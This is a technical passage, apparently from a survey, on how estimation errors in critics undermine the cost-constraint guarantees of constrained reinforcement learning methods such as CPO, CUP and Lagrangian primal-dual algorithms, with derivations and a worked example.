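A worse mistake is to assume that nothing more can happen after the cut. Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues (2017), in *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning*, call this a common error in tasks that would otherwise continue. The cost estimate then leaves out any harm after the cut. If a car drives into a junction on the last recorded step and would collide on the next one, the program assigns no cost to driving on. This makes the advantage estimate wrong, and the missing costs also lower the estimated total. When Pardo and colleagues bootstrapped at the cut instead, a simulated one-legged robot trained in episodes of 200 steps learned to hop for at least a million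 steps.

In tasks that end at a fixed time, the value of a state depends on the time left. If the critic's input omits the time, the critic learns an average of the state's value over early and late visits. On a pole-balancing task, PPO without this input learned a nearly constant value, while PPO with it learned that the value falls as the end approaches.

Much of this error probably doesn't affect how actions compare, because all actions at a given step lead to states with the same time left. But if one action leads to a state with a higher cost per step, a critic whose estimates reflect an average amount of remaining time will understate the difference between actions early in the episode and overstate it near the end.

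### Minimizing over noisy cost estimates

When an algorithm selects the lowest of several cost estimates, the result is biased low even if each estimate is right on average. Suppose there are two ways around an obstacle, each with a true expected cost of 5. The estimate for each is too high or too low by 1, independently and with equal probability. The lower of the two estimates is 4 in three cases out of four and 6 in the remaining case, so its average is 4.5, which is 0.5 too low. With ten such options, the lowest estimate would almost always be 4.

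The bias depends on how close the options' true costs are. If the true costs are 5 and 6, the lower estimate averages 4.75, which is 0.25 below the true minimum. The algorithm also picks the worse option a quarter of the time, so the true cost of its choices averages 5.25. If the true costs are 5 and 7, the noise can at most produce a tie, so the bias disappears.

*Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration* states the general inequality for costs, which is that the expected minimum of noisy estimates is at most the true minimum. A cost version of Q-learning, a method that learns action values directly, uses this minimum in its training target, so the bias passes from state to state. If the two-option choice above occurred in ten successive states, the estimate for the state before them would be about 4.7 too low.

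Most algorithms in this report train a separate policy and never take an explicit minimum over actions. *Addressing Function Approximation Error in Actor-Critic Methods* (2018) shows that a similar bias can still arise for rewards, because the policy moves toward actions that the critic overrates. The paper on underestimated costs reverses the argument. Let π̂ be the policy after a small step that lowers the estimated cost, and π* the policy after an equally small step that lowers the true cost. On average over states,

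estimated cost of π̂ ≤ estimated cost of π* ≤ true cost of π* ≤ true cost of π̂.

The outer inequalities hold because each policy does better on the measure used to choose it. The middle one is the assumption that the critic does not already overestimate the cost of π*. Under this assumption, optimization does not correct underestimation and can create it where the critic was right on average. This does not mean that every cost critic ends up underestimating cost.

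It also applies to deterministic policies and critics that score individual actions. CPO uses GAE instead, and its critic learns from the costs of the policy that produced the data, without taking a minimum. But CPO still selects among candidate policies using noisy estimates. Candidates that favor actions with underestimated costs are more likely to appear to meet the limit, so the selected policy's predicted cost tends to be too low even if every advantage estimate is unbiased. The same paper reports that costs were underestimated during CPO training, but this result alone does not establish the cause.

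Selection would cause only a level error if it lowered all cost estimates equally. But the noise is probably largest in rarely visited states, which often include the dangerous ones. The estimated costs of actions that lead there would then be too low relative to the alternatives, which is an advantage error.

### Discounted estimates and undiscounted limits

The remaining errors would occur even with a perfect critic. One source is the mismatch between discounted estimates and limits on undiscounted cost. *SB-TRPO* (2025) gives 25 as a typical limit in Safety Gymnasium, a widely used set of tasks. Suppose a policy has 25 unsafe steps spread evenly over a 1,000-step episode. With γ = 0.99, its discounted cost is 2.5. An algorithm that compared this number with the limit of 25 would allow ten times as many unsafe steps. Lowering the limit to 2.5 would help only while the costs stayed evenly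 spread, because late unsafe steps add little to the discounted cost.

Averaging the observed, undiscounted episode costs can avoid this level error, but the advantage error remains if the cost advantages still come from a discounted critic. An action that causes a cost of 10 after 150 steps adds about 2.2 to the estimate with γ = 0.99 and about 0.005 with γ = 0.95.

*e-COP* (Agnihotri, Ramachandran and colleagues, 2024) removes the discount from the theory by defining return and cost as plain sums over a fixed-length episode. It derives a matching version of the performance difference identity, with a separate advantage function for each time step. It also argues that discounted algorithms may fail to meet limits on an episode's total cost.

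Their experiments support this only weakly. In two tasks with a cost limit of 25, CPO finished with average costs of 33 and 35, while e-COP finished at about 24. But FOCOPS, another algorithm designed for discounted costs, finished at about 25 in both. e-COP also differs from CPO in other ways, such as an added penalty that steadies the cost near its limit. In *SaFormer* (2023), a study of learning from fixed datasets, every competing method exceeded the limit on undiscounted cost. That limit was also numerically different from the one used for discounted cost, so discounting may not be the only reason.

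The policy update contains another mismatch. In theory, it should weight a state reached at step t by γ^t. Zhang, Laroche and colleagues (2020) note in *A Deeper Look at Discounting Mismatch in Actor-Critic Algorithms* that practitioners usually omit this weight while still using a discounted critic. With γ = 0.99, a state at step 200 should count about 13% as much as the first state, but without the weight the two count equally.

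*Analysis of On-Policy Policy Gradient Methods Under Distribution Mismatch* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) examines the consequences when all action values are exact. If the policy is a table with separate entries for each state, training still converges to the best return. Each state can improve independently, so the weights affect only the speed. A neural network shares its parameters between states, so an update may improve some states at the expense of others, and the weights influence which ones. For such policies, the paper bounds the error in the gradient and shows that it vanishes as γ approaches 1.

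These results cover rewards without a cost limit. An algorithm like CPO also predicts how much an update will change the total cost, and that prediction depends directly on the state weights. If the weights are wrong, the predicted cost can be on the wrong side of the limit even if every cost advantage and the current total cost are exact.

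## Per-update bounds that include estimation error

Several papers have restated the improvement theorems for imperfect estimates, with an extra penalty for estimation error in each bound. If the penalties in a bound together exceed the predicted gain, the bound no longer proves that the update helps, even if the update does help.

### A penalty for advantage error

*Easy Monotonic Policy Iteration* (Achiam, 2016) derived the return bound that CPO later used. Its Corollary 2 gives a version of the bound that allows any advantage estimator Â.

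The derivation starts from the fact that the true advantages in a state average to zero under the old policy π. The new policy's average advantage is therefore the sum, over actions, of the change in probability times the advantage. Writing A as Â + (A − Â) splits this sum into two parts:

E_π′[A] = (E_π′[Â] − E_π[Â]) + Σ (π′(a|s) − π(a|s)) · (A(s,a) − Â(s,a)).

The part in brackets contains only estimates, so a program can compute it. The remaining sum depends on the unknown errors. Let c(s) be the largest absolute advantage error of any action in state s. The absolute changes in probability add up to 2·TV(s), so the sum is at least −2c(s)·TV(s). Inserting this into the bound for exact advantages gives

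J(π′) − J(π) ≥ 1/(1−γ) · E[Â(s,a) − m(s) − 2(c(s) + γε′/(1−γ)) · TV(s)],

with states from the old policy and actions from the new one. Here m(s) is the old policy's average estimated advantage in state s, and ε′ is again the size of the new policy's largest average true advantage in any state.

As printed, the bound also penalizes a constant shift of all the estimates in a state, which does not affect how the actions compare. Because the corollary allows any estimator, one can add a constant to the estimates in each state before calculating c(s). The best constant makes c(s) half the gap between the highest and lowest error. For example, if a cost critic at the crossing underestimates the cost of driving on by 4 and is right about braking, adding 2 to both estimates reduces c(s) from 4 to 2.

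### Which steps the bound can certify

Suppose an update moves a small probability h from the action with the lowest estimated advantage to the one with the highest. This raises the predicted average advantage in that state by h times the difference between the two estimates (the spread), which is the most that any change of the same total variation can achieve. The penalty for advantage error is 2c(s)h. The other penalty contains ε′, which itself shrinks with h, so it is negligible for a small enough step. The bound can therefore certify a small step only if the spread exceeds 2c(s) in at least one state that the old policy visits.

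For example, if two actions have estimated advantages of 0.3 and −0.1, the spread is 0.4. The bound can certify a small step if c(s) is 0.1 but not if it is 0.25. An error of 0.25 is large enough that the second action could actually be better, because the first action's advantage may be overestimated by 0.25 and the second's underestimated by 0.25, and no theorem could rule this out from c(s) alone.

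Advantage error also reduces the size of the steps that the bound can certify. If the policy changes in only one state, ε′ is at most h times the true spread, which is at most the estimated spread plus 2c(s). The bound then certifies any step with

h < (1−γ)/(2γ) · (spread − 2c)/(spread + 2c).

With γ = 0.99 and exact advantages, this allows a change in probability of about 0.005. With a spread of 0.4 and c(s) = 0.1, it allows a change of 0.0017. A neural network usually cannot change its policy in only one state, so the predicted gain must exceed the penalties on average over all the states where the policy changes.

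Achiam's algorithm based on this bound has a problem separate from estimation error. Since ε′ depends on the new policy, Achiam replaces it with ε, the largest absolute advantage of any action in any state, calling this "one additional small step of bounding". However, ε does not shrink as the policy change gets smaller. The predicted gain from exact advantages is at most 2ε times the average total variation, while the penalty at γ = 0.99 is 198ε times the same average. The penalized objective is therefore highest at the old policy. For any γ of 0.5 or more, the guarantee that the return never falls holds only because the algorithm never changes the policy. The paper contains no experiments that might have revealed this.

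TRPO's idealized algorithm avoids this problem because its penalty grows with the square of the total variation. But when the advantage estimates contain error, even a bound of that kind needs a penalty proportional to the step, because the error gives the surrogate the wrong slope at the current policy, and the resulting error in the surrogate grows in proportion to the distance moved.

### Bounds for an arbitrary critic

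Achiam's Theorem 1 does not involve c(s). It holds for any function f of the state, including a badly trained critic. Achiam and colleagues later added an upper bound, which extends the result to costs.

Let δ_f be the one-step error of GAE with f as the critic. For any policy,

J(π) = E[f(s₀)] + 1/(1−γ) · E[δ_f],

where s₀ is the starting state and the second average is over the states and actions of π. This follows from the same cancellation as in Kakade and Langford's proof. In the difference between two policies' returns, the starting term cancels. Using the old policy's states in place of the new one's then leads to

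J(π′) − J(π) ≥ 1/(1−γ) · (L_f(π′) − (2γε_f/(1−γ)) · E[TV(s)]).

L_f(π′) is the change in the average of δ_f over the old policy's states when the new policy chooses the actions instead of the old one. The constant ε_f is the largest absolute value, across all states, of the average of δ_f under the new policy.

The true value function does not appear in this bound. A program can estimate L_f and the total variation from recorded data. It can also estimate the average of δ_f in the states it has visited often, but the maximum also covers states it has rarely or never visited.

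Error in f enters the bound through ε_f. If f is the old policy's true value function, δ_f averages to zero in every state under the old policy, so ε_f shrinks as the new policy approaches the old one. For any other f, this average is nonzero in at least one state. The average is the one-step residual, the difference between the critic's prediction and the next reward plus the next prediction. As the step shrinks, ε_f approaches the largest residual in any state, so the penalty becomes proportional to the step instead of its square.

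At γ = 0.99, the factor 2γ/(1−γ) is 198. The bound can certify a small step only if the spread of one-step estimates in some visited state exceeds 198 times the largest residual. The factor 1/(1−γ) outside the brackets multiplies the gain and the penalty equally, so it does not affect which steps the bound certifies.

Suppose each reward is between 0 and 1 and the critic's predictions are between 0 and 100, so the spread is at most 100. If the residual is 1 in one state and −1 in another, the bound can certify a small step only when the spread exceeds 198, so it certifies none. This can happen even if the policy almost never reaches either state.

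The factor cannot be any smaller in the worst case. Suppose one action leads to a region where the residual is always 1, and another leads to a region where it is always −1. The critic is then 100 too low in the first region and 100 too high in the second, because a constant error almost cancels between one state and the next, leaving a residual only a hundredth of its size. After discounting by one step, the estimated difference between the two actions is wrong by exactly 198.

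Achiam observes that the bound is exact when f is the new policy's own value function, because all the residuals under the new policy are then zero and the penalty disappears. Using this f would require evaluating each candidate policy, which takes too much computation, but the result shows that the penalty measures how far f is from the new policy's values.

*Monotone and Conservative Policy Iteration Beyond the Tabular Case* (Eshwar, Thoppe and colleagues, 2025) restricts the direction of the critic's error instead of its size. For every state and action, the critic's prediction must not exceed the reward plus the discounted prediction for the next step. Such a critic never overestimates the true action values. If rewards are never negative, a critic that always predicts zero meets this requirement, so training can start from there. Each later critic must predict at least as much as the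 one before.

The resulting guarantee is that the estimates never fall and the true return is always at least as high as the estimate. This differs from monotonic improvement because the return itself can still fall from one policy to the next, though not below the current estimate. If the only estimates the network can represent that satisfy the inequality are very low, the guarantee is weak.

Eshwar and colleagues prove this for finite sets of states and actions. In their experiments with simulated robots, the critic's estimates were often, but not always, below the observed returns. The guarantee requires the inequality to hold everywhere, so it doesn't apply to a critic that satisfies the inequality only in most states.

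### A bound for GAE

Yang and colleagues derive bounds specifically for GAE, whereas the bounds so far do not depend on how a program combines rewards and predictions. They use these bounds as the basis of their algorithm, constrained update projection (CUP), which first improves the policy without regard to cost and then moves it back to the nearest policy that meets an estimated cost constraint.

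Their bound contains the factor γλ(|S|−1) + 1, where |S| is the number of states. With γ = 0.99 and λ = 0.95, the settings in their experiments, this factor is about 94 for 100 states and 940,000 for a million. A simulated robot has continuous positions and velocities, so it has infinitely many states, and the bound is vacuous for any change to the policy, however small.

The factor comes from a step in the proof of their Lemma 3 that replaces the sum of the total variation over all states with |S| times the total variation in a single state. The two are equal only in special cases, such as when the policy changes by the same amount in every state. If the policy changes only in a state it almost never visits, the sum can be far larger than |S| times the average over visited states.

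A more direct argument gives a bound that does not depend on the number of states. The modified state distribution in the printed bound is a mixture of the starting states and the usual discounted distribution, with weights of 16% and 84% for γ = 0.99 and λ = 0.95. The starting states do not depend on the policy, so only the discounted part can differ between the old and new policies. The result that Achiam uses for that part shows that the total difference is at most 2γ/(1−γ) times the average total variation. At these settings, this is smaller than the printed bound whenever there are at least two states, so the printed bound on the difference still holds even though its proof does not.

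The more important limitation is that Propositions 1 and 2, which Yang and colleagues use to design CUP, cover the form of GAE but not its bias in practice. Their Theorem 1 allows any function as the critic, but the propositions set the critic equal to the old policy's true value function, which makes GAE unbiased. An inexact critic would bring back the residual from Achiam's theorem.

CUP adds a distance penalty with weight β to the predicted cost, so lowering β relaxes the constraint. Yet Yang and colleagues also guarantee that, for the complete algorithm, the true cost exceeds its limit by at most an amount proportional to β, and they conclude that the excess disappears as β goes to zero. With λ = 0, their cost surrogate is the same as CPO's, which predicted a cost of 3 for a policy with a true cost of 4 in the example with two crossings. If the limit were 3 and β were zero, the constraint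 would accept this policy even though its true cost exceeds the limit by 1.

CUP nevertheless did well in practice, which the bounds do not explain. In all five tasks in the main comparison, its average cost at the end of training was slightly below the limit, for example 99.1 with a limit of 103.

### Errors that do not shrink with the step

In Achiam's bounds, the penalty for estimation error at least falls to zero with the size of the step. Some other bounds subtract a fixed amount. Terpin, Lanzetti and colleagues (2022), in *Trust Region Policy Optimization with Optimal Transport Discrepancies*, replace the KL divergence with a transport cost. This is the least effort needed to turn one distribution over actions into another, where moving probability between similar actions takes little effort. Their Proposition 4 is

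J(π′) ≥ J(π) + k/(1−γ) · E[T(s)] − 2‖A − Â‖/(1−γ),

with states from the new policy. T(s) is the transport cost in state s, k is a non-negative price per unit of transport that follows from the size of the trust region, and ‖A − Â‖ is the largest advantage error of any action in any state.

With γ = 0.99 and a largest error of 0.1, the last term is 20. It stays at 20 even if the policy does not change, in which case the true loss is zero. The bound can therefore certify only updates with a large predicted gain, and shrinking the trust region makes this harder.

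Unlike the bounds of TRPO and CPO, this one has no penalty for using the old policy's states. The exact solution moves probability only to actions with higher estimated advantages, and does so separately in every state. If the estimates are right, the new policy is better whichever states it visits. A neural network that shares parameters between states can only approximate this solution, so its update may lack the guarantee.

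The derivation of Corollary 2 also works with the new policy's states, which avoids the fixed term by replacing the last term with 2/(1−γ) times the average of c(s)·TV(s). The advantage error at each state then matters only in proportion to how much the policy changes there.

A fixed term arises when a proof bounds the error of each policy's score separately. *Curvature-Equilibrated Policy Optimization for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) does this for an algorithm that adds a bonus for random behavior to the reward. If the critic's action values are wrong by at most ε_Q, its scores for the old and new policies can each be wrong by ε_Q, so their difference can be wrong by 2ε_Q. Over all later steps, this error can add up to 2ε_Q/(1−γ). But two similar policies choose mostly the same actions, so most of the error in their scores is shared and cancels in a direct comparison.

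Fixed losses add up over many updates. If each of ten updates may lose 20, the bound allows a total loss of 200, which is more than the whole range of returns when rewards lie between 0 and 1 and γ is 0.99. *Is One Step Enough for Offline Policy Improvement?* (2026) proves a bound in which the critic's error does not accumulate. The critic stays fixed during a chain of updates, and each update improves the policy's score under this critic, apart from optimization errors. Only the first and last scores have to be compared with the true returns, so a critic error of at most ε adds only 2ε to the bound on the total loss, however many updates there are. The paper does not assume that ε is small in a trained system. The argument fails when the program refits the critic after every update, as TRPO and CPO do, because the scores before and after the refit come from different critics.

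*Approximate Next Policy Sampling* (2026) addresses a different weakness, the use of the largest error anywhere. Its bound uses the critic's mean error over its training distribution, which is much easier to estimate than a maximum. The paper also drops Kakade and Langford's cautious mixing of old and new policies, which reduces the expected gain along with the distribution shift. A full update has a larger expected gain to offset the critic's error, but its penalty for distribution shift is proportional to the shift, whereas a mixture's penalty falls with the square of the step size.

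### Bounds on cost

The same derivation gives a bound for constrained updates. This bound has one more source of error than an improvement bound, the estimate of the old policy's total cost, because a constraint compares the new policy's total cost with a fixed limit. An improvement bound concerns only the difference between the two policies' returns, so an error in the old policy's estimated return does not affect it.

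Let u be the level error, here the amount by which the program underestimates the current policy's total cost. Let c_C(s) be the largest cost advantage error in state s. Suppose the new policy meets the estimated constraint, in which the estimated total plus the predicted change is at most the limit d. Replacing the estimates with true values, as in Corollary 2, gives

J_C(π′) ≤ d + u + 2/(1−γ) · E[(c_C(s) + γε_C/(1−γ)) · TV(s)].

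Every error except u is multiplied by TV(s), so it shrinks as the step gets smaller. The level error u is not reduced. If the program underestimates the total cost by 1, the true cost may exceed the limit by 1 even if the policy hardly changes.

With γ = 0.99 and the usual KL limit of 0.01, an advantage error of at most 0.1 in every state raises the permitted cost by as much as 1.4. The remaining term comes from the change in visited states and is the excess that CPO's guarantee already allowed even with exact values.

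A program could add safety margins to the constraint. But with a margin for level error, a safe policy close to the limit may fail the stricter constraint, so the old policy is no longer always a permitted choice. When it is not, the program must lower the cost, and it can certify a small step that does so only if the spread of estimated cost advantages exceeds 2c_C(s) in some visited state. The safety factor that Achiam and colleagues add to the cost offsets a level error only if it raises the estimated total by at least u.

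### A worked example

A task with a single state separates the effects of the two errors, because the old and new policies cannot visit different states. At each step, a machine runs either fast or slow. Running fast earns more but has a cost of 0.2, while running slow has no cost. With γ = 0.99, a policy that runs fast with probability p has a total cost of 0.2p/(1−0.99) = 20p. The starting policy chooses each speed half the time, so its cost is 10. The limit is 12, which the best permitted policy reaches by running fast 60% of the time.

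At the starting policy, the true cost advantages are 0.1 for fast and −0.1 for slow. Suppose the program measures the current total cost exactly but estimates cost advantages at half their true size, here 0.05 and −0.05. It then predicts that raising p by 0.1 adds 1 to the cost, but the true increase is 2. Without a trust region, it raises p to 0.7, where it predicts a cost of exactly 12 but the true cost is 14.

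In the next round, the program measures the cost of 14 and has to lower it by 2. Its estimate of the effect is still half the true value, so it moves p back to 0.5 and the cost falls to 10. The policy alternates between these two values indefinitely.

With a KL limit of 0.01, the first update can raise p only to about 0.57, which gives a cost of 11.4. The second update is within the trust region and overshoots to 12.6. The third returns to 11.4, and the cost keeps alternating between these two values. With a KL limit of 0.001, the cost rises more slowly and eventually alternates between about 11.8 and 12.2. A smaller trust region therefore reduces the violation but does not remove it.

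Now suppose the cost advantages are exact but the estimated total cost is always 1 too low. The program stops when its estimate reaches 12, when the true cost is 13. The KL limit affects only how long it takes to get there.

| Error | KL limit | True cost after updates 1, 2, 3 and 4 |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | 12, 12, 12, 12 |
| Cost advantages halved | None | 14, 10, 14, 10 |
| Cost advantages halved | 0.01 | 11.4, 12.6, 11.4, 12.6 |
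| Total cost 1 too low | None | 13, 13, 13, 13 |
| Total cost 1 too low | 0.01 | 11.4, 12.8, 13, 13 |

This example has only one state, so the distribution of visited states cannot change. Without the term for that change, the bound matches the first overshoot exactly. The advantage error is 0.05 and the total variation is 0.2, so the permitted excess is 200 × 0.05 × 0.2 = 2. The general formula includes the term, which adds about 158 and brings the permitted cost to 172, although a machine that always runs fast has a cost of only 20.

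Halving the estimated cost advantages is also a borderline case. If k is the ratio of estimated to true cost advantages, an update without a KL limit multiplies the signed distance from the cost limit by 1 − 1/k. For k = 0.5 this factor is −1, so the cost alternates between equal distances above and below the limit. For k = 0.8 the factor is −0.25, and the cost soon settles at the limit. For k = 0.4 it is −1.5, and the swings grow until p reaches 0 or 1 or a trust region stops them. Overestimation is safer, since with k = 2 the cost approaches the limit from below and each update halves the remaining distance.

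If the program halved the reward advantages instead, it would choose the same candidate, because that candidate would still have the highest surrogate. Choosing the candidate with the best return requires only the right ranking, but checking a cost constraint also requires the right size for each predicted change. An estimator can therefore be good enough for TRPO and still cause constraint violations in CPO.

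If the cost estimates have the wrong sign, measuring the total no longer helps. A program that wrongly estimated that running fast lowers the cost would detect that the cost exceeded 12, but would then run fast more often to lower it.

These errors affect Lagrangian methods differently, because such methods adjust the weight on cost using only the measured total. If the cost advantages are half their true size, a weight twice as large compensates. CUP's implementation adjusts its weight the same way, since Yang and colleagues assume that the predicted change is close to zero for similar policies. But neither method corrects a level error. If the estimated total is always 1 too low, the weight stops rising at a true cost of 13.

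### The unknown advantage error

Using any of the bounds with c(s) requires a limit on the difference between the estimated and true advantages, but the true advantages are unknown during training. Achiam discusses the same difficulty for the constant ε. A worst-case value may make the steps too small, while a reasonable guess may allow the policy to get worse. For c(s), a worst-case value can rule out every step, since it may exceed half the spread.

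In a simulator, one could measure the error by starting many fresh runs from the same state, but even in the fast/slow task this takes a lot of data. The discounted cost of one run has a standard deviation of about 0.7, so estimating the cost of one action in one state with a standard error of 0.05, which is half the true advantage, takes about 200 runs. At 500 steps each, that is 100,000 steps, as many as in CPO's larger batches.

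The bound needs only an average of c(s) over visited states, so measuring a random sample of states would take less work. But the error in that sample is likely to be smaller than the error that matters for the update, because the average gives more weight to states where the policy changes most, and the optimizer tends to shift the policy toward overrated actions.

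## Convergence theorems for constrained training with inexact critics

The bounds so far each cover a single update. Theorems about Lagrangian methods usually cover a long training run, and bound either the average violation over its policies or the violation of the final policy. An inexact critic adds an error to these bounds that longer training does not remove.

### Alternating between policy and cost weight

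A Lagrangian method looks for a policy π and a cost weight λ ≥ 0 that solve

max over π, min over λ, of J(π) − λ(J_C(π) − d).

Minimizing over the weight λ increases it while the cost exceeds the limit d. Such methods are also called primal-dual, with the policy as the primal variable and λ as the dual variable.

Jain, Vaswani and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Painless Policy Optimization for Constrained MDPs*, analyze updates of this kind. Written for costs, a simple version is

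π_new(a|s) ∝ π(a|s) · exp(η₁ · (Q̂(s,a) − λQ̂_C(s,a))),

λ_new = λ + η₂ · (Ĵ_C − d), kept between 0 and a cap U,

where η₁ and η₂ are step sizes, and ∝ means that the probabilities are rescaled to sum to 1. The estimated total cost Ĵ_C is the average of Q̂_C over the starting states and the policy's actions, so the same cost critic drives both updates.

In the crossing example, a critic that estimated the cost of driving on as 1 instead of 5 made the two actions appear equally costly. It also puts the policy's total cost at 1 instead of 1.4, so if the limit is 1.2, λ falls even though the policy violates the constraint. Measuring the total from observed costs would make λ rise instead, but it would reach its cap without making braking any more likely.

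### A floor proportional to the critic's error

Theorem 3.1 of Jain and colleagues assumes that every estimated action value, for reward and for cost, is within ε of the true value throughout the run. After T rounds, the average violation is at most

(a term that shrinks as 1/√T) + ε · [(1+U)/(1−γ) + U] / (U − λ*),

where λ* is the optimal weight. The bound on the average shortfall in return has a similar floor, without the division by U − λ*. More training reduces only the first term.

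Both floors depend on the slack, the gap between the limit and the lowest achievable cost. Jain and colleagues set U to 2/(slack · (1−γ)), twice the largest possible λ*. With γ = 0.99, a slack of 10, and rewards and costs between 0 and 1 per step, the floors are up to 212ε for the violation and 2,120ε for the return. A critic error of 0.1 allows an average violation of 21 and a return shortfall of 212, which is more than the whole range of returns.

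By comparison, a cost critic that was 0.1 too low everywhere would cause a violation of only 0.1. Most of the factor accounts for a worse case, in which the critic's errors make the wrong action look better in state after state and the losses add up.

The paper also bounds ε for a critic that is a weighted sum of n features. If the best such critic is within ε_b of the true values everywhere, the fitted one is within ε_b(1+√n), plus a sampling error that shrinks with more data. With 100 features, the fitted critic's error can be up to 11 times that of the best one, even with unlimited data. The program must also be able to start episodes from every pair in a carefully chosen set of state-action pairs, which can number up to 5,050 for 100 features.

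For NPG-PD, a primal-dual method from 2020, the violation floor is proportional to the fourth root of ε_b, so lowering it tenfold requires a critic 10,000 times as accurate. The floor also depends on the largest ratio, across states, between how often the best policy visits a state and how often episodes start there. This ratio can be infinite, which makes the bound vacuous.

Jain and colleagues compared three algorithms on a pole-balancing task with linear critics, and all three met both constraints. But the researchers had selected the hyperparameters partly for meeting those constraints, so this is weak evidence that critic error does little harm.

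### What an average over training permits

The violation in this theorem is an average, so policies below the limit offset policies above it. With a limit of 25, a run whose costs alternate between 0 and 50 has an average violation of zero. Müller, Alatur and colleagues (2024) point out in *Truly No-Regret Learning in Constrained MDPs* that an algorithm can score perfectly on this measure while being unsafe in every second episode.

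Such swings occur because λ keeps rising until the cost falls to the limit, and by then it may be so high that the policy becomes overcautious. λ then falls and the cost rises again. In an experiment in *Last-Iterate Convergent Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Methods for Constrained MDPs* (2023), NPG-PD's final policy violated the constraint because of these swings. *Cancellation-Free Regret Bounds for Lagrangian Approaches in Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (2023) says that earlier Lagrangian guarantees allowed violations to cancel because of these oscillations. *Primal-Dual Representation Learning for Low-Rank Constrained MDPs* (2026) calls the measure that allows cancellation soft violation, and the sum of the excesses alone hard violation. Soft violation can be zero while hard violation grows linearly with the number of episodes.

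The average guarantee does apply to a mixture policy, which stores every policy from the run and picks one at random. If it picks again for each episode, its expected cost meets the limit, apart from the floor. But in the alternating example, a robot that picked once and kept its policy would have an even chance of keeping one with a cost of 50. *Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained MDPs* (Lu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) considers this unacceptable for safety-critical uses. The mixture also doesn't prevent harm during training, which matters when training happens outside a simulator.

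To damp the swings, Müller and colleagues add to the objective a bonus for random behavior and a penalty on large λ. For problems with few states, they prove that the hard violation grows more slowly than the number of episodes, so the average excess per episode tends to zero.

### Guarantees for the final policy

Mondal and Aggarwal (2024), in *Last-Iterate Convergence of General Parameterized Policies in Constrained MDPs*, use the same two terms for a wider class of policies, including some neural networks. They prove that the final policy's expected violation is of order

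ε + ε_bias^(1/6),

where ε is now a target accuracy that more training can reduce. If ε_bias is 0.01, the second term is 0.46, constants aside. Lowering it to 0.1 would take an ε_bias of one in a million.

Despite its name, ε_bias measures the limits of what the policy class can represent, not the bias of the critic. An ideal update would change each action's log-probability in proportion to its advantage, but a network with limited parameters can only approximate this change. ε_bias bounds the mean squared error of the approximation, computed with true advantages over the states and actions of the optimal policy for the damped problem. A policy table with a separate entry for every state and action has an ε_bias of zero, but a biased critic could still make its updates wrong.

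The theorem does not need to account for critic bias because the algorithm has no critic. It tries every action from a sampled state in a simulator and adds up the rewards and costs until a random stopping time. Because the chance of stopping at each step is 1−γ, the plain sum is an unbiased estimate of the discounted value. With γ = 0.99 and four actions, one gradient estimate takes about 600 simulated steps. If a biased critic replaced these simulations, the resulting bias in the update direction would appear in the proof alongside the square root of ε_bias and raise the floor in a similar way.

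The sixth root comes from the damping. Representation error can move the final policy away from the damped solution by a squared distance of about √ε_bias/τ, where τ is the strength of the two added terms, and the violation grows with the square root of that squared distance. The damping itself shifts the solution by about τ. The two effects balance at τ = ε_bias^(1/6). Weaker damping would reduce the shift but amplify the effect of representation error.

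This result holds only on average over training runs, so a single run may end with a larger violation. Mondal and Aggarwal leave a high-probability version to future work. The result also assumes that every change in the parameters noticeably affects the policy, which may not be true for common policies that are nearly deterministic.

Lu and colleagues define ε_bias differently, as the largest error, over all states and actions, of the best critic that is linear in the policy's features. Their theorem gives a final violation of order ε if ε_bias is at most of order ε⁴. They list three earlier results that need ε⁶, ε⁸ and ε¹⁶, though for differently defined errors. For a target violation of 0.1, these requirements range from 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻¹⁶, ignoring constants. Under their theorem, halving the violation takes about 11 times as many policy updates and an ε_bias 16 times smaller, and longer training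 does not reduce ε_bias.

Much of this sensitivity is present even when λ is fixed. With γ = 0.99 and the step size Lu and colleagues use, a lemma they take from earlier work bounds the policy's shortfall from the best weighted objective at about 60,000 times the largest critic error.

### Human judgments in place of a critic

*Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Method for Safe Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Kline and Wei, 2026) explicitly bounds the error in the constraint estimate. In each round, M people compare pairs of recorded episodes for helpfulness and for harmlessness, and the method estimates the advantages from these comparisons. The same people also judge whether single episodes are harmless enough, and the method uses these judgments to estimate the level of the constraint. The theory assumes a known link function, which converts a difference in scores into the probability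 of a given answer. The method applies the inverse of this function to the share of people who gave that answer to estimate the difference.

The average violation is then at most of order

1/√T + L√(log M / M) + γ^H/(1−γ),

where H is the episode length and L is the maximum slope of the inverse link function. The last term comes from cutting episodes short. It is only 0.002 in their experiment, with γ = 0.9 and H = 80. The middle term comes from asking a limited number of people. Since the inverse link function is curved, applying it to a noisy share gives a biased estimate even if the share is right on average. Averaging over more episodes does not remove this bias, but asking more people about each episode reduces it.

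The middle term can be very large. With γ = 0.9 and scores between 0 and 1 per step, the total scores of two episodes can differ by up to 10. For the usual logistic link function, L is then about 22,000, so even with 256 people the term exceeds 3,000. In the paper's 10-state simulation, the violation fell at about the same rate with 16, 64 or 256 simulated evaluators, so the bound greatly overstated the effect there.

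Liu, Kline and Wei call the middle term the bias of human feedback, but it doesn't include systematic misjudgment. If everyone overlooked the same kind of harm, asking more people would not correct the error. The first of their two algorithms also needs comparisons for every action in every state, which is impossible for a language model.

### Zero violation in small problems

Much stronger guarantees are possible when there are few states. *Learning Policies with Zero or Bounded Constraint Violation for Constrained MDPs* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) proves that, with a probability as close to 1 as the user chooses, no policy in the entire run exceeds the cost limit.

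Their algorithm counts the number of times, N, that it has tried each action in each state at each step of an episode, and adds a margin proportional to 1/√N to the average observed cost. The margin is large enough to cover errors in both the costs and the estimated transition probabilities. The algorithm then considers only policies whose total cost, including the margins, is within the limit, and picks the one with the highest optimistic estimate of reward. Untried actions have the largest margins, so at first a policy can choose them only with a small probability.

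In the early episodes, there may be no policy that passes this test. The algorithm therefore starts with a policy known to be strictly below the limit and repeats it until the margins on that policy's actions are small enough.

Besides this safe starting policy, the method needs a known distribution of starting states and few enough states and actions to try each combination many times. It must also solve an optimization problem whose size grows with the number of states, actions and steps. Even tiny problems require a lot of data. With 10 states, 4 actions, 10 steps per episode, a billion episodes and 95% confidence, the margin on one action falls below 0.1 only after about 35 million visits.

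A second algorithm in the same paper does not need a known safe policy, only a cost level below the limit that some policy is known to achieve. It is a Lagrangian method that trains against a stricter limit. Its total violation stays bounded however long the run, although safe episodes can again offset unsafe ones in this total.

### Training against a stricter limit

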